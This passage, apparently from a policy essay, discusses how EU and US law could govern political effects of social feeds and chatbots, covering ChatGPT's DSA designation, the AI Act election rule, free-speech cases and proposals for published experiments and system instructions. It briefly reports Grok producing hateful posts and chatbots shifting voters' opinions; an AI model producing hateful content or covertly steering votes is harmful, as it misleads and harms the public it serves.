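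Cases about elections have moved more slowly. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission began investigating how TikTok had handled risks to the vote, and the case was still open a year later. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* looks at the Romanian election and later ones in Germany and Poland, and calls the picture "sobering". The Commission has been investigating X's ranking algorithm since December 2023. In January 2026, it extended that case and opened another about the Grok chatbot, partly to determine whether X assessed the risks before it added the chatbot's functions.

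The Commission has been more willing to demand changes to feeds because of their effects on users' health. It told TikTok to change its "For You" feed over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A feed that makes users more or less conservative will have many more defenders than one that makes teenagers ill.

### Does the law cover what ChatGPT says in conversation?

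On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest category. The decision relied on OpenAI's report that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. This number leaves out people who used ChatGPT without searching the web. The average for the six months to September was 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

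OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for yearly audits, publish an archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, because this affects which news organisations people read. The assessment should also compare how ChatGPT performs in different languages, since the DSA requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences. Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots made significantly more errors about elections in languages other than English.

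It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the designation doesn't cover most of the chatbot's conversations. Under this reading, the law would apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Experiments have found large effects on opinion in the second kind of conversation.

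Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how Article 34 could cover the chat function. The article applies to risks from a service "and its related systems", and the chat function could be a related system of the search engine. They also point to a precedent for the narrow reading, which would leave the chat function out. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. According to MLex, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and conversation count as one service.

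The broader reading is more practical. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, points out that ChatGPT now determines automatically when to search the web. On the narrow reading, the law could cover a question about a candidate one day but not cover the same question the next, depending on whether ChatGPT ran a search, which the user might not notice. Researchers studying the chatbot's influence on voters would also have to divide single conversations into regulated and unregulated parts.

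Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have caused a different problem, concerning liability. Platforms are usually not liable for illegal posts they don't know about, because users wrote the posts. Stan argues that giving a chatbot the same protection would imply that someone else produced its answers, although the company's own model generates them.

### The AI Act's election rule

The EU's AI Act also classes as high-risk AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign's schedule. Developers of the high-risk systems will have much the same duties as makers of high-risk medical devices, but only from 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election.

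The word "intended" limits the rule considerably. The rule would cover a campaign's chatbot that texts voters to win their support. It probably would not cover a general chatbot that recommends a candidate when a user asks, because its maker sells it for other purposes. American medical device law has the same gap for chatbots that give health advice.

### Free-speech objections in the United States

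The United States has no general law like the DSA, and parts of such a law would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a company expresses its own views when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

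The court did not decide whether this protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. X's feed would be hard to classify because its predictions come from what users do, but the company chose to make a reply count ten times as much as a like.

Rules that only require disclosure are usually easier to defend. American courts generally allow the government to make a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and treated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X had challenged the law, and the court agreed that these reports would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An American version of the DSA's duty to describe "negative effects on civic discourse" would face the same objection. A duty to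 publish ranking weights or the results of experiments might survive, because companies would be disclosing facts.

The law on chatbots is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output counted as protected speech.

A good argument against letting governments supervise political feeds is that officials who can order a company to protect civic discourse can also press it to hide criticism of themselves. The DSA reduces this danger by requiring companies to respect freedom of expression and usually letting them choose their own measures, but a company that fears a large fine may still remove too much. Without any rules, though, a platform's owner can secretly change what millions of voters see. The argument applies most to orders to promote or demote particular opinions and least to requirements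 to disclose what an algorithm does.

The American government has treated the DSA as a threat to free speech. The Trump administration criticised the fine on X, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* notes, though the fine concerned badges, advertisements and data rather than political posts. In July 2025, President Trump made his own demands about political content in AI by ordering federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A government has much more freedom to set conditions for what it buys than for what citizens use, but it still has to decide which answers are neutral.

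### Medicine has an outcome that public debate lacks

People disagree about medical decisions too, such as how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to catch one more emergency. But almost everyone agrees that it is better for a patient to survive, so researchers can test a treatment by counting deaths and can check surrogate outcomes against that count.

Public debate has no measure comparable to survival in health care. A regulator could measure false beliefs, hostility between parties, uncivil posts, the variety of views people see, or voter turnout, but one can improve while another gets worse. When Meta replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones in 2020, Facebook users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether one cares more about civility or accuracy, and there is no later outcome that both sides would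 accept as settling the disagreement.

People disagree even about whether reducing hostility is good. The experiment that hid hostile posts on X made people feel warmer towards the other party. Many people would welcome this, but a voter who believes the other party threatens democracy might think the anger was justified. The disagreement is greater when an algorithm changes people's views on immigration or taxes, because whether the change is harmful depends on which views are right, and that is what people are debating.

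Some researchers and campaigners have tried to make the law's phrase more precise. Liberties' *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse* starts from what a working democracy needs, but people who agree that it needs informed citizens will still disagree about which sources inform them. CERRE's *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* proposes benchmarks for how well companies manage risks to elections. People can agree on good management more easily than on good debate, but a company that manages risks well can still have a harmful algorithm.

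People agree much more on a few narrow questions. A chatbot should give the correct date of an election, and it shouldn't attribute a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Regulators could set minimum standards for this kind of accuracy now, much as they do for the sensitivity of a medical device. These standards would not cover persuasion, since a chatbot can change someone's vote using only accurate facts.

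### Proposals that don't require an agreed outcome

Companies could be required to measure several effects and publish all the results, without anyone deciding in advance which results are good. Before a major ranking change, a platform would give the new version to a random group of users and compare their opinions, knowledge and hostility with those of a control group.

Large platforms could do this easily. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, as in X's 2023 experiment, would require about 1,100 people per group. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would require about 40,000 per group, and the two groups together would be less than 0.2% of the users of a platform with 45 million. Such a small shift could still matter because, if opinions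 follow a bell curve, it would move about 0.8% of people across the middle, or 360,000 people on that platform.

The main objection is that a company might still choose the questions least likely to embarrass it. Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that appear only when everyone gets the new feed. If angry posts reach more people, politicians may write more of them, and the control group will see those too. Users might also object to an experiment on their political opinions, but a company that changes everyone's feed without measuring the effects takes a larger risk and learns less.

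Independent replication would reduce the need to trust the company. Researchers could repeat its experiments with their own questions, using data obtained under the DSA or using browser extensions that reorder a feed. But their results may describe an algorithm that the company has already replaced, as happened with X's 2023 feed. Outside researchers also can't change the feed of a representative sample of users without the company's help, and the DSA gives them a right to data but not to run experiments. Wider access to people's reading habits and messages would also create privacy risks.

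A third proposal is to let users choose their own feed, so that neither the company nor the government has to decide what is good for them. The DSA already requires large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling (predicting someone's interests or behaviour from their personal data). But few people change a default, and in the X experiment, switching the algorithmic feed off did not reverse its apparent effects. Whichever feed people choose, they are also still affected by the votes of those who chose differently.

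The idea is even harder to apply to chatbots. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that ChatGPT users could switch off its memory of earlier conversations. But a user may reveal their job, an illness and a political opinion in a single conversation, and ChatGPT will use all of them in its answers. Removing that information would make the conversation useless.

Chatbot companies could also publish the standing instructions they give their models, as xAI promised to do in 2025. This would reveal an instruction to favour one candidate, and companies would be disclosing a fact rather than giving an opinion. But readers can't reliably predict what effect an instruction will have. xAI needed experiments to find out which lines had caused Grok's hateful posts, and telling chatbots to use facts can make them less accurate.

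Many of a chatbot's behaviors also come from post-training and do not appear in any instruction. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that some of a chatbot's content policies are "implemented at the technical level" rather than written as rules. Published instructions would therefore be most useful together with a record of how the model behaves under them, including what happens when someone changes a line.
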